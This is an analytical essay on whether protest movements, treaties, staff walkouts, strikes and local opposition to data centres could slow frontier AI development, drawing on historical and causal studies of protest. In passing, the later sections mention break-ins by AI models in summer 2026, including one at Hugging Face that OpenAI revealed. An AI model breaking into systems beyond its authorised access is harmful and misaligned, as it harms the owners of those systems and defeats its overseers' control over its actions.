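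On 21 November 2026 the convention's 128 members agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the text uses "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that members will draft the rules before deciding whether to make them binding. The coalition counts 98 countries that support binding rules or are open to them, but the United States prefers voluntary norms and Russia argues that existing law is enough. Even if drafting finishes on time, it will end more than 15 years after the campaign's launch.

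Countries can avoid a veto by negotiating elsewhere. Talks on landmines under the same convention disappointed campaigners in 1996, so Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and 122 of them signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the treaty still reduced the use of mines because many other armies had them. But a frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the developers.

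### Why stopping a decision is quicker

The protest against the two copyright bills in January 2012 succeeded in two days partly because the Senate had scheduled a vote on one of them for 24 January, and because the protesters didn't have to agree on a better bill. The bill's supporters needed 60 of the 100 senators to proceed, so opponents needed only 41. Several senators who had sponsored it withdrew their support on the day Wikipedia shut down its site in protest, and the Senate's leader then called off the vote.

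Suppose a bill has to pass five stages, such as committees, votes in two chambers and a president's signature, and has an 80% chance at each. Its chance of becoming law is

0.8⁵ = 0.33.

Opponents who reduce the bill's chance at one stage to 20% cut its overall chance to 8%, while supporters who make one stage certain raise it only to 41%. Supporters have to win at every stage, so opponents can put all their effort into the weakest one.

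This difference usually favours AI developers, because they don't need permission to train a more capable model and can continue if Congress does nothing. Campaigners for restraint have the advantage only where an AI project needs approval, such as planning permission for a data centre, or where the industry wants a new law. In July 2025, for instance, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on states regulating AI.

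If a law required a licence for every large training run, each new model would need government approval, and a campaign might stop one in weeks, as the five European governments stopped new crops. But Congress would have to pass that law first, and passing laws is slow.

### The movements nobody remembers

Campaigners tend to cite abolition because it succeeded, and a list of famous movements like it makes success look more common and faster than it is. Suppose that of ten campaigns started in the same year, three win within five years, two win after more than 20, and five fade away. A historian who studies only the winners would find that three in five won within five years, although a new campaign's chance of doing so would be three in ten.

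The table includes two less successful campaigns, the freeze and autonomous weapons, but they are famous too. A proper estimate would need a list of campaigns compiled as they began, including those that never got beyond a few meetings. Without such a list, nobody can derive a probability for AI from these eight rows.

Even an enormous movement can lose. In 1842 the Chartists, who wanted the vote for all British men, delivered a petition with more than three million signatures, and the Commons refused to hear them. Most of their demands eventually became law, but not all British men got the vote until 1918.

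The choice of starting date can also distort how long a movement seems to have taken. Quakers in Pennsylvania wrote a protest against slavery in 1688, and counting from then makes abolition take almost a century longer. For AI, the count could start from the open letter of March 2023 or from the researchers' warnings of September 2026. Counted from the letter, the campaign is already three years and nine months old. At that age, the movement against nuclear tests had won no binding rule, while the movement against genetically modified crops had stopped new approvals across the EU.

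### How closely AI resembles these cases

| What sped up decisions | Where it helped | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Fallout on the Lucky Dragon; ozone loss over Antarctica | For jobs and electricity bills, but hardly for loss of control |
| Cheap substitutes | Roll-on deodorants; ordinary soya | For some users, but not for companies competing to lead |
| Few producers | CFC makers; the nuclear powers of 1963 | Yes, for now |
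| An existing forum | Parliament; the EU's approval system | National legislatures, but no world body that controls training |
| A veto point | The Senate vote of 2012; EU crop approvals | For data centres and some bills, but not for training |

The clearest advantage for a movement to shape AI is that AI has few producers. Having few producers helped with CFCs because the largest one expected to sell the replacement, and with nuclear tests because each government could check on the others. A small group with no substitute to sell and no way to verify a halt may race instead. An existing forum doesn't guarantee speed either, since the one in Geneva let opponents of rules on autonomous weapons veto them.

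*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and is built by private companies, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where the cases differ, because it can show which policies won't transfer. The negotiators of the nuclear test ban, for example, could leave out whatever they couldn't verify, but a ban on AI training that covered only easily detected runs would push developers towards runs that are harder to detect.

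The nuclear freeze campaign's demand is closest to what Stop the AI Race wants, because it asked rivals to stop together. The campaign against autonomous weapons is similar in other ways, because it began before the harm was widespread and the leading military powers didn't want binding rules. Neither campaign won what it asked for within a decade. The quickest victories, over crops and copyright, stopped things that still needed approval.

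In the older cases, a law that came late could also still work. British ships carried hundreds of thousands of Africans across the Atlantic while Parliament argued, and nothing could undo that, but the trade didn't become harder to ban each year, and the next vote could still end it. If Barnett is right about training methods, AI does become harder to ban each year, and a law won after an 18-year campaign may be too late to stop it.

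These movements spent much of their time waiting, though. Once leaders wanted a result, Grenville's bill passed in under three months and the Moscow negotiators needed less than two weeks. Hatz describes a similar opportunity after the Second World War, when governments seriously discussed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control. But the Soviet Union rejected the American plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. An AI movement could shorten the wait by having a proposal ready that the Chinese and American governments might both accept.

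## Does mass protest change policy, and can it backfire?

A law that follows a long campaign may have passed for other reasons. Suppose an accident doubles worry about AI in one city. More residents join a march, and their representative in Congress, who reads the polls, votes for an AI bill. The representative might have voted the same way if nobody had marched, but a comparison of cities would still show a correlation between bigger marches and support for the bill.

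A reader quoted in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, thought protest had clearly changed events in Eastern Europe in 1989 but found clear examples harder to name in democracies. To find one, researchers need something that changes the size of a protest without changing what people think. Several have used rain, which keeps some people at home whatever their politics.

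### The Tea Party rallies of 2009

The Tea Party was a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009, the tax filing deadline, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies in more than 500 places. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared counties where it rained that day with counties that had the same chance of rain but stayed dry.

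In the House elections of November 2010, the Republican vote in dry counties was higher by 1.04% of the population. The dry weather had raised attendance at the rallies by only about 0.083% of the population, so each extra protester was worth

1.04 ÷ 0.083 ≈ 12.5 extra Republican votes.

The margin of error is wide, from about four votes to 21. Democratic votes barely changed.

The rallies also affected politicians already in office. In 2010, House members from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote out of 24 than members from rainy ones. Democrats from dry districts were nine percentage points more likely to retire.

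Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered because people met there, formed local groups and persuaded their neighbours. A dry rally in 2009 roughly doubled local attendance a year later. The effect on House votes also lasted. If politicians had been treating crowd size as a measure of public opinion, the effect should have faded as they got better information, since good weather made some crowds misleadingly large.

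Even so, in March 2010 Congress passed President Barack Obama's healthcare law, which the Tea Party bitterly opposed. The movement had more effect on congressional elections than on what Congress then did.

The method assumes that rain affected votes only through the rallies. Mellon reviewed 289 studies in *Rain, rain, go away* and listed 194 ways this kind of assumption could fail. For example, bad weather might have reduced newspaper coverage of a rally as well as attendance. Madestam and colleagues repeated their analysis with rainfall on other April days since 1980 and found no combined effect as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rallies probably helped the Republicans, but 12.5 votes per protester is too precise an estimate to use for planning.

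### Peaceful and violent protest in the 1960s

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. He compared how counties voted in successive presidential elections, depending on whether there had been a protest within 100 miles in the previous two years. Peaceful protests raised the Democratic vote share by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points in mostly white counties.

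Wasow also used rain to study the 137 violent protests that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. In places where dry weather made violence more likely, the Democratic share among white voters was 5.6 to 7.9 points lower that November. Rain earlier or later in April, when there was little violence, made no clear difference. Simpler comparisons gave a drop of less than two points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Assuming an effect of about two points, Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the violence, and the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

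News coverage helps explain the difference. Peaceful protests led to front-page headlines and speeches in Congress about civil rights, while violent ones led to headlines and speeches about riots. Peaceful marchers won especially strong sympathy when police used violence against them. Police attacked marchers in Selma, Alabama, on 7 March 1965, and the Voting Rights Act became law five months later. AI marches have had no comparable confrontation, so they are unlikely to get similar coverage.

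Violence could also quickly produce results that the protesters didn't want. A week after King's death, an anti-riot measure backed by conservatives became law as part of a civil rights act, though the act also banned housing discrimination.

The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying these results directly to the present, because racial politics have changed and the destruction in the 1960s was far greater than in recent unrest. He and his colleagues had found that a riot in Los Angeles moved some voters to the left on education spending.

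### Fourteen recent waves of protest

Both of those studies concern famous movements. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) instead looked at every large wave of American protest from 2017 to 2022 that they could identify. They found 14, including the Women's Marches, the climate strikes and the March for Our Lives against gun violence. They tracked tweets, Google searches and survey answers before and after each wave, and compared counties with more protest to counties with less.

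Online interest in the protesters' cause jumped in most of the waves but returned to normal within two weeks. Most waves had almost no effect on opinions or voting. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, which moved opinion on race and increased support for the Democrats, although these effects were weaker under some methods. Size doesn't explain this, because two Women's Marches and the March for Our Lives were larger.

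In a revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), Gethin and Pons add that Black Lives Matter increased legislative activity on race. They suggest that protest has more effect when it breaks rules. But Floyd's death and the video of it were also unusual, so we can't tell from one exception which feature made the difference.

| Protests | Comparison | Effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
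| Tea Party rallies, 2009 | Dry and rainy counties | About 12.5 Republican votes per extra protester | 19 months |
| Peaceful civil rights protests | Counties near to and far from a protest | Democrats up 1.6 to 2.5 points | Up to two years |
| Violent protests, April 1968 | Dry and rainy areas | Democrats down 5.6 to 7.9 points among white voters | Seven months |
| 14 waves, 2017 to 2022 | Before and after, and between counties | Almost none, except for Black Lives Matter | Online interest gone in two weeks |

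These results can all be true. A comparison between counties misses any effect a march has nationwide through television, so Gethin and Pons may have underestimated the effect of some protest waves. The Tea Party also followed its rallies with local organising, and an election came 19 months later.

Nearly two-thirds of Americans already think AI development is too fast, so an AI movement would gain less than most movements from a shift in opinion. It needs people to rank AI higher among the issues they care about, and protest can have that effect. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, during a wave of peaceful protest. It then fell almost as quickly, so a movement needs a bill ready while people are paying attention.

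### The marches against the Iraq war

On 15 February 2003 millions of people in hundreds of cities marched against the coming invasion of Iraq. American and British forces invaded 33 days later. The British government had put the war to a vote in Parliament on 18 March. Although 139 of its own Labour MPs backed an amendment opposing it, Tony Blair won easily because the Conservatives supported him.

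Many of the marchers lived in countries that had no say in whether to invade Iraq. President George W. Bush made the main decision, and most Americans supported the war when it began. By February he had sent a large army to the region, which made it hard to back down. A crowd in London that demands a halt to AI development is in a similar position, since the power to halt it lies mostly with American companies and the US government.

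Opposition had more effect in Turkey, where the United States needed permission to invade Iraq from the north. Nearly all Turks opposed the war, and tens of thousands protested in Ankara on 1 March while parliament debated whether to give permission. The motion narrowly failed. Turkish opponents only had to block an approval, and their success changed the route of the invasion but didn't prevent it.

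### Social Change Lab's research on AI

Nobody has published a comparable causal study of protest over AI. The closest work is *AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), a report by Social Change Lab, a British group that researches social movements. It describes a movement that is small, concentrated in rich countries and divided between those worried about present harms and those worried about extinction. It estimates that civic efforts to make AI safer receive less than 0.1% of the money spent on AI worldwide, and recommends more coordination and more funding for local groups.

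As Transformer reported, they also argue that movements may be "particularly well-suited" to AI because it changes quickly and unpredictably. Their survey of who is campaigning can show that the movement lacks money and unity, but not that a richer and more united movement would change policy.

A 2025 essay by Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence shows how easily a campaign can get credit for a decision. It describes the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom facial recognition software had misidentified, as a rallying point for activists who forced cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before the arrest. Activists did campaign for that ban, and other cities passed theirs later, so the essay is wrong only about what prompted San Francisco's decision.

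More recent work by Social Change Lab found that AI-enabled warfare worries people most, and The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* infer that it is the issue most likely to bring them out to protest. But the campaign against autonomous weapons never drew large crowds, even though most people in many countries opposed the weapons. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* asks for money to test messages in experiments with people in the United States or Britain. These experiments could show what makes people say they would act, and perhaps what makes them act.

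### The argument over a mass movement

Some people who want safer AI think a mass movement would make that outcome less likely. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025 by the AI policy writer Leicht, makes the fullest case for this view. Leicht expects most recruits to join because of jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies, since arguments about losing control of AI are complicated and have never caught on as a political platform. Those concerns are also easier to turn into demands, so they could take over the movement.

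Leicht adds that useful policies keep changing as AI does. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking for something unworkable, but its members might see any new demand as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count deaths. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction that way, so members of an AI movement can't easily tell whether a new policy is working.

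There is some evidence that protest movements are slow to change their demands. PauseAI's October 2024 proposal used GPT-4 as its limit, and campaigners at October's walkout over AI carried signs about water. But British abolitionists changed their main demand from ending the slave trade to ending slavery itself. An AI movement could do the same if it asked for a result, such as independent checks before a company trains a more capable model, and left the technical limit to specialists.

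Leicht also worries that a movement would damage the support and expertise that already exist. In Leicht's view, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws because senators believed the opposition to the ban was genuine. If they learned that donors had paid people to organise that opposition, they might discount all public concern about AI. Protesters' mistakes could also discredit researchers who advise governments, especially if the same donors fund both.

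Opponents do make this attack. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. They can point to the Future of Life Institute, which plans to spend $100,000 a month on videos and other content. But politicians haven't stopped listening. Members of both parties introduced AI safety bills in 2026 and founded a caucus on the subject that November, well after these efforts had become public.

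Some insiders also doubt that outsiders understand the subject well enough. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed" by passionate people with a poor grasp of the situation, citing the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replied that experts underestimate the public's ability to follow complex subjects. Taiwan's discussion of online fraud supports her, because 450 ordinary people produced usable proposals. But they had time, information and a moderator, which a crowd at a march doesn't have.

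Rogers thinks a varied movement can work if everyone agrees on one overall goal, as climate groups agree on limiting warming, but she wasn't sure AI campaigners could find one. Felix De Simone, organising director of PauseAI's American branch, says the group accepts people with any worry about AI as long as they support its solutions. That condition should protect the group from takeover, but it also turns away many potential members. De Simone calls a pause "broadly popular", but more Americans chose a slowdown than a halt when a Quinnipiac poll offered both.

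Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, makes the opposite case to Leicht's. In it, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that whoever organises will shape the result. In McCoy's view, worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would bring people in, and extinction would be the end point of those fears. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, extinction came last among people's concerns about AI.

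McCoy also says that talk of extinction won't get hundreds of people to a protest. PauseAI UK has since drawn hundreds in London with a demand for a treaty, and tens of thousands signed up with PauseAI after researchers warned in September that AI might kill everyone. The message has therefore drawn more people than McCoy expected, but not yet a crowd large enough to worry a government. Local opposition to data centres has achieved more. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) lists places that have temporarily halted construction, including New York State and Thailand, amid objections from residents and strain on electricity and land.

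Luccioni and LaCroix nevertheless think protest against "AI" in general helps the companies. They argue that the word covers too many technologies to be a clear target, and that warning people a product could destroy civilisation advertises its power. They are right that vague demands lead to vague laws. The advertising argument is weaker now that AI's abilities look less exaggerated, since much of what AI has done in 2026 would have sounded like hype a few years ago.

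Leicht prefers small organisations that each speak for one group on one issue, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Keeping them separate would limit the damage if one made a mistake. They could win useful laws on copyright or child safety, but none would have a strong reason to demand limits on training frontier models.

### If AI becomes a party issue

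De Simone says campaigners must avoid "at all costs" a partisan split over AI like the one over climate change. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay by a veteran campaigner on inequality and emissions, calls such a split almost inevitable. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the US Senate, which one party rarely has, so a cause that only one party supports can wait many years to become law.

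A gap has opened between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's figures suggest that this is because liberals have grown much more worried since 2023 that AI could end humanity, while conservatives haven't. Protests over AI were probably too small to cause this. Trump's support for the industry and the money both sides are spending on campaigns are likelier causes. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it.

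Opposition to the companies still comes from both parties. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Bernie Sanders both endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and most Republicans think AI is moving too fast. But a movement that stays neutral gives up one source of influence. The Tea Party and the civil rights movement gained power partly by helping one party win elections. A neutral AI movement has to persuade both parties that its supporters will change their votes over AI, and so far few voters rank the issue highly enough to switch.

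### Radical flanks and violence

A radical flank is the part of a movement that uses more confrontational tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest. It can help moderates by drawing attention to the cause and making them look reasonable, or harm them if the public blames the whole movement for what a few people do.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg and colleagues reported experiments in which extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, reduced support for the movement that used them. But experiments published by Brent Simpson and colleagues in 2022 found that one group's radical tactics increased support for a more moderate group with the same cause. A more extreme agenda alone did not increase support for the moderate group.

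Something similar seems to happen outside the laboratory. After Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022, Markus Ostarek and colleagues found that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. They surveyed the same people before and after, but had no comparison group unaware of the protests. Rogers gives the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021. The public disliked the tactic, but Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a prominent issue, which more moderate groups then used to win policy changes.

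Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if people see them as clearly separate. The two are hard to keep separate in a movement this small. Stop AI's Guido Reichstadter has marched with Stop the AI Race, and several groups share speakers and supporters. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, after little more than two weeks because clips had surfaced of him talking about burning down AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

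Violence is a greater danger to a protest movement than disruption is. Gethin and Pons found that protests generally cause no political backlash unless they turn violent. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it feared an attack by an expelled co-founder of Stop AI. Stop AI had alerted the company and the police, and no attack took place.

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over the previous two years. Some people online cheered the attacker on. PauseAI condemned the attack, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers".

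Nobody seems to have measured the attack's effect on opinion. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their lives was almost the same in March and September, so the attack didn't visibly reduce worry about AI. But that question doesn't cover opinions of the campaigners, and the break-ins by AI models that summer could have hidden a small change. Wasow's results suggest that repeated violence would do much more harm, by shifting news coverage from the danger of AI to the danger of protesters.

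### Whether small reforms weaken a movement

Campaigners who want a ban have to decide whether to welcome anything less. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred compare this choice with older arguments over whether socialists should oppose welfare reforms that might pacify workers, or whether animal rights activists should oppose larger cages that make farming look kinder. The paper discusses an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that preventing small AI accidents could make people complacent and a ban less likely. On this view, it might be better to let some accidents happen and use them to win support.

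The size of the two effects matters. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20% without a ban and zero with one, and a ban has a 10% chance of passing. The total risk is

0.90 × 20% = 18%.

Now suppose a modest reform halves the chance of a ban to 5%, but makes AI safe enough to cut the risk without a ban to 15%. The total risk becomes

0.95 × 15% = 14.25%.

The reform is worth having even though it does real damage to the campaign for a ban. It would do more harm than good only if, with the reform in place and no ban, the risk were still above about 18.9%.

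Partial concessions weaken some protest movements but not others. Much of the protest against nuclear tests faded after the 1963 test ban treaty, which removed the harm that people noticed. Britain's 1788 law against crowding on slave ships didn't satisfy abolitionists, because the slave trade remained as offensive as before. By the same logic, an AI movement would probably lose more supporters if electricity near data centres became cheaper than if a law made companies report dangerous abilities. Those reports might even give campaigners new evidence.

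Sterri and Skjelbred reject allowing accidents, partly because it would let people be seriously harmed for an uncertain benefit. They would use anger over job losses instead, and suggest that campaigners might have to support rapid automation for a while so that workers feel its effects together. They acknowledge that this is ethically dubious, that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, and that the plan might fail if workers found out about it. The plan also depends on large job losses arriving before AI becomes dangerous. AI hasn't yet had large effects on employment, and if superintelligence is only one to four years away, a campaign that waited for those losses could easily start too late.

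## Could a smaller group act faster?

Some groups may not need to wait for a mass movement, because they already control something AI companies need. Engineers can withhold their work, residents planning permission, and customers their money. A group's leverage is how much it can delay or change by withholding something others need.

It depends largely on how hard the group's members are to replace. Suppose a hospital has four anaesthetists and 40 porters. If the anaesthetists stop work, all surgery stops, and hiring others takes three months. If the porters stop, half the surgery stops, but an agency can send new porters within a week. Roughly,

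delay = share of the work that stops × time until somebody replaces the group.

The anaesthetists can therefore make the hospital lose three months of surgery, while the porters can make it lose only half a week, even though there are ten times as many porters.

A group also has to hold out longer than the other side. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) uses a definition of bargaining power that includes both the ability to impose costs on an opponent and the ability to avoid or absorb one's own.

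### The geneticists' moratorium

The fastest precedent comes from biology. By 1973 American scientists could join genes from different species and copy them in bacteria. At a conference that June, some of them worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease, and wrote to the National Academy of Sciences. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second put genes from animal viruses, including viruses that might cause cancer, into bacteria.

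As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. The worldwide halt began 13 months after the first alarm and lasted seven months, without protest marches or legislation. It took almost no time to implement because the people who agreed to stop were the people who would have done the experiments.

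Few laboratories could do this work, and their leaders knew one another. They gave up two kinds of experiment for a few months and carried on with the rest. Most relied on public grants that funders could withdraw, and many feared that politicians would impose harsher rules if scientists did nothing.

Biologists also had little reason to cheat. They competed fiercely to be first, but they could get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed them. An AI company can train a better model in secret and make money from it without explaining how it did so. Its managers also have investors who lose money during a halt, and few geneticists had investors in 1974. In *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008), Berg recalled that most of the scientists worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors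 worked for companies.

The geneticists could also see how their halt would end, because they planned to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent, so a company that stops can't tell its investors when it will start again.

### Protests by AI company staff

AI researchers are also a small profession, and their employers need them. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that researchers should "vote with their feet" because they are in short supply.

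Google's staff used this power in 2018. In March, news broke that the company was supplying AI to Project Maven, a US military programme that analysed drone footage. About 3,000 employees, only about 3.5% of the workforce, signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. Belfield credits such victories to the scarcity of AI talent and a strong shared culture.

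But the programme continued with other contractors, including Palantir. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with Israel's government, and in 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) notes that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened while military work has grown. Still, in early 2026 nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

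OpenAI's employees gave the strongest demonstration of staff leverage in November 2023, in a dispute that had nothing to do with slowing AI. After the board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back. He returned within five days. OpenAI could not have replaced nearly its whole staff, and the employees risked little because Microsoft was ready to hire them.

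### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

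The signatories wanted the option of a pause but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The letter soon had 1,224 signatures, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). In an early count quoted by thezvi, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those percentages use total headcounts from LinkedIn, so the share among researchers was probably higher. Hardly anyone from SpaceXAI seems to have signed.

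The mild request divided people who fear superintelligence. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter "softpedaling" because it described a good future as "not guaranteed" when many experts see a substantial chance of catastrophe. thezvi replied that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. Both can be right, since the broad wording allowed Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist to sign but did not require either of them to make any immediate change at work.

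OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter almost immediately. Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, as Axios reported, so its staff were asking for something their employer wanted. In September several company leaders called for a slowdown. That month a bipartisan group of House members urged House leaders to respond to AI's "warning shots", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). The phrase suggests that the break-ins mattered more to them than the letter. Nobody has shown that the letter caused either development.

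The 2026 letter used less leverage than the one over Maven. Google's staff opposed a particular contract that their managers could cancel. The 2026 signatories addressed a government that doesn't employ them, and they didn't withhold or threaten anything.

Researchers at every frontier company could go further by pledging to stop work on more capable models for, say, three months, but only if enough colleagues at rival companies pledged the same. Organisers would need to check that each signatory really worked at a frontier company without revealing the names to managers. Many researchers are in the United States on work visas, and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. American labour law protects strikes over pay and conditions much more clearly than strikes over what a company makes.

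### Why staff leverage may not last

Staff have a financial reason not to use their leverage. When OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return, many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis had put the sale at risk. If an engineer holds $5 million in shares and expects a long pause to cut their value by a fifth, supporting the pause would cost her $1 million, far more than a protester pays for a train ticket to a march. Wealth can also have the opposite effect, since someone who has already sold $5 million in shares can afford to resign.

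*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, distinguishes leaving an organisation from staying to complain. If the most worried researchers leave one by one, each can speak freely, but the company can replace them as they go, and those who remain are less likely to object. A hundred resignations on the same day would be far more disruptive than the same number spread over two years.

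AI is the biggest threat to staff leverage. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code by June 2026, according to Axios. People still chose much of what to build and checked the results, so this doesn't mean Claude did 80% of the work.

Ajeya Cotra's formula for research speed, the square root of labour times computing power for experiments, gives a rough estimate of a strike's effect. If half the research labour stops and computing power stays the same, progress on better methods slows to √0.5, or about 71%, of its normal speed. A six-month strike would then delay those methods by a little under two months.

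Now suppose AI supplies nine-tenths of the research labour and can carry on without the strikers. If half the human staff walk out, only 5% of the labour stops, and research slows to √0.95, or about 97.5%, of its previous speed. The same six-month strike would delay research by about five days.

The second result assumes that AI can replace people. If each researcher directs a team of AI agents that cannot work without instructions, a walkout by half the staff still halves the labour, however much of the work the agents do. Staff leverage could stay high for a while and then fall suddenly once the agents no longer need directing. Researchers who intend to use that leverage have a reason to act while their companies still depend on them.

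### The Hollywood writers' strike

A union can make a walkout easier to organise, because it already has members, negotiators and rules against working during a strike. The Writers Guild of America, which represents about 11,500 film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023, partly over AI. The union said the studios had rejected its proposed limits on AI and offered annual meetings about technology instead.

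The strike lasted 148 days. Under the contract that ended it, a studio can't treat AI as a writer or use AI-generated text as source material in order to reduce a writer's credit or pay. It can't force a writer to use AI, and it has to tell writers if material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees.

Studios couldn't easily replace the writers, and actors began their own strike in July, which stopped most of the remaining productions. It also helped that AI could not yet write a script that a studio would film, so the studios gave up little by accepting limits on it. The contract ran only until May 2026, so the writers would have to bargain again when the studios had much better AI.

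The writers won control over how their employers used AI. They did not stop anyone from training models, and the contract did not settle whether studios could use scripts as training data. Nurses or teachers could win similar rules at work without affecting the pace of frontier AI, because unions bargain more often with companies that use AI than with those that build it.

### Towns that refuse data centres

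Residents near a planned data centre can affect the builders more directly. Frontier models depend on data centres, which need land, electricity and usually water, and local governments control access to some of these.

In April 2026, the utility authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, halted new water and sewer services for data centres for a year. Fortune (2026) reported that the decision held up a project by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. In August, the law firm McGuireWoods counted more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions on data centres (*State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, 2026).

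In the newest count, by the climate company Relae, opposition stopped 16 American data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Relae valued all 16 at $64 billion.

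Another tracker, Data Center Watch, run by the research company 10a Labs, gives much higher numbers because it includes delays. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) describes a record first quarter. The second-quarter numbers were lower, but the affected projects still amounted to more than half of the large projects it began tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

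| Period | Tracker | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

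The trackers count different things, so the drop from 45 to 16 doesn't mean that opposition collapsed over the summer. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Relae, under its former name, found 46 stalled, blocked or withdrawn projects between January 2024 and May 2026. Data Center Watch found more than that in the first three months of 2026 alone.

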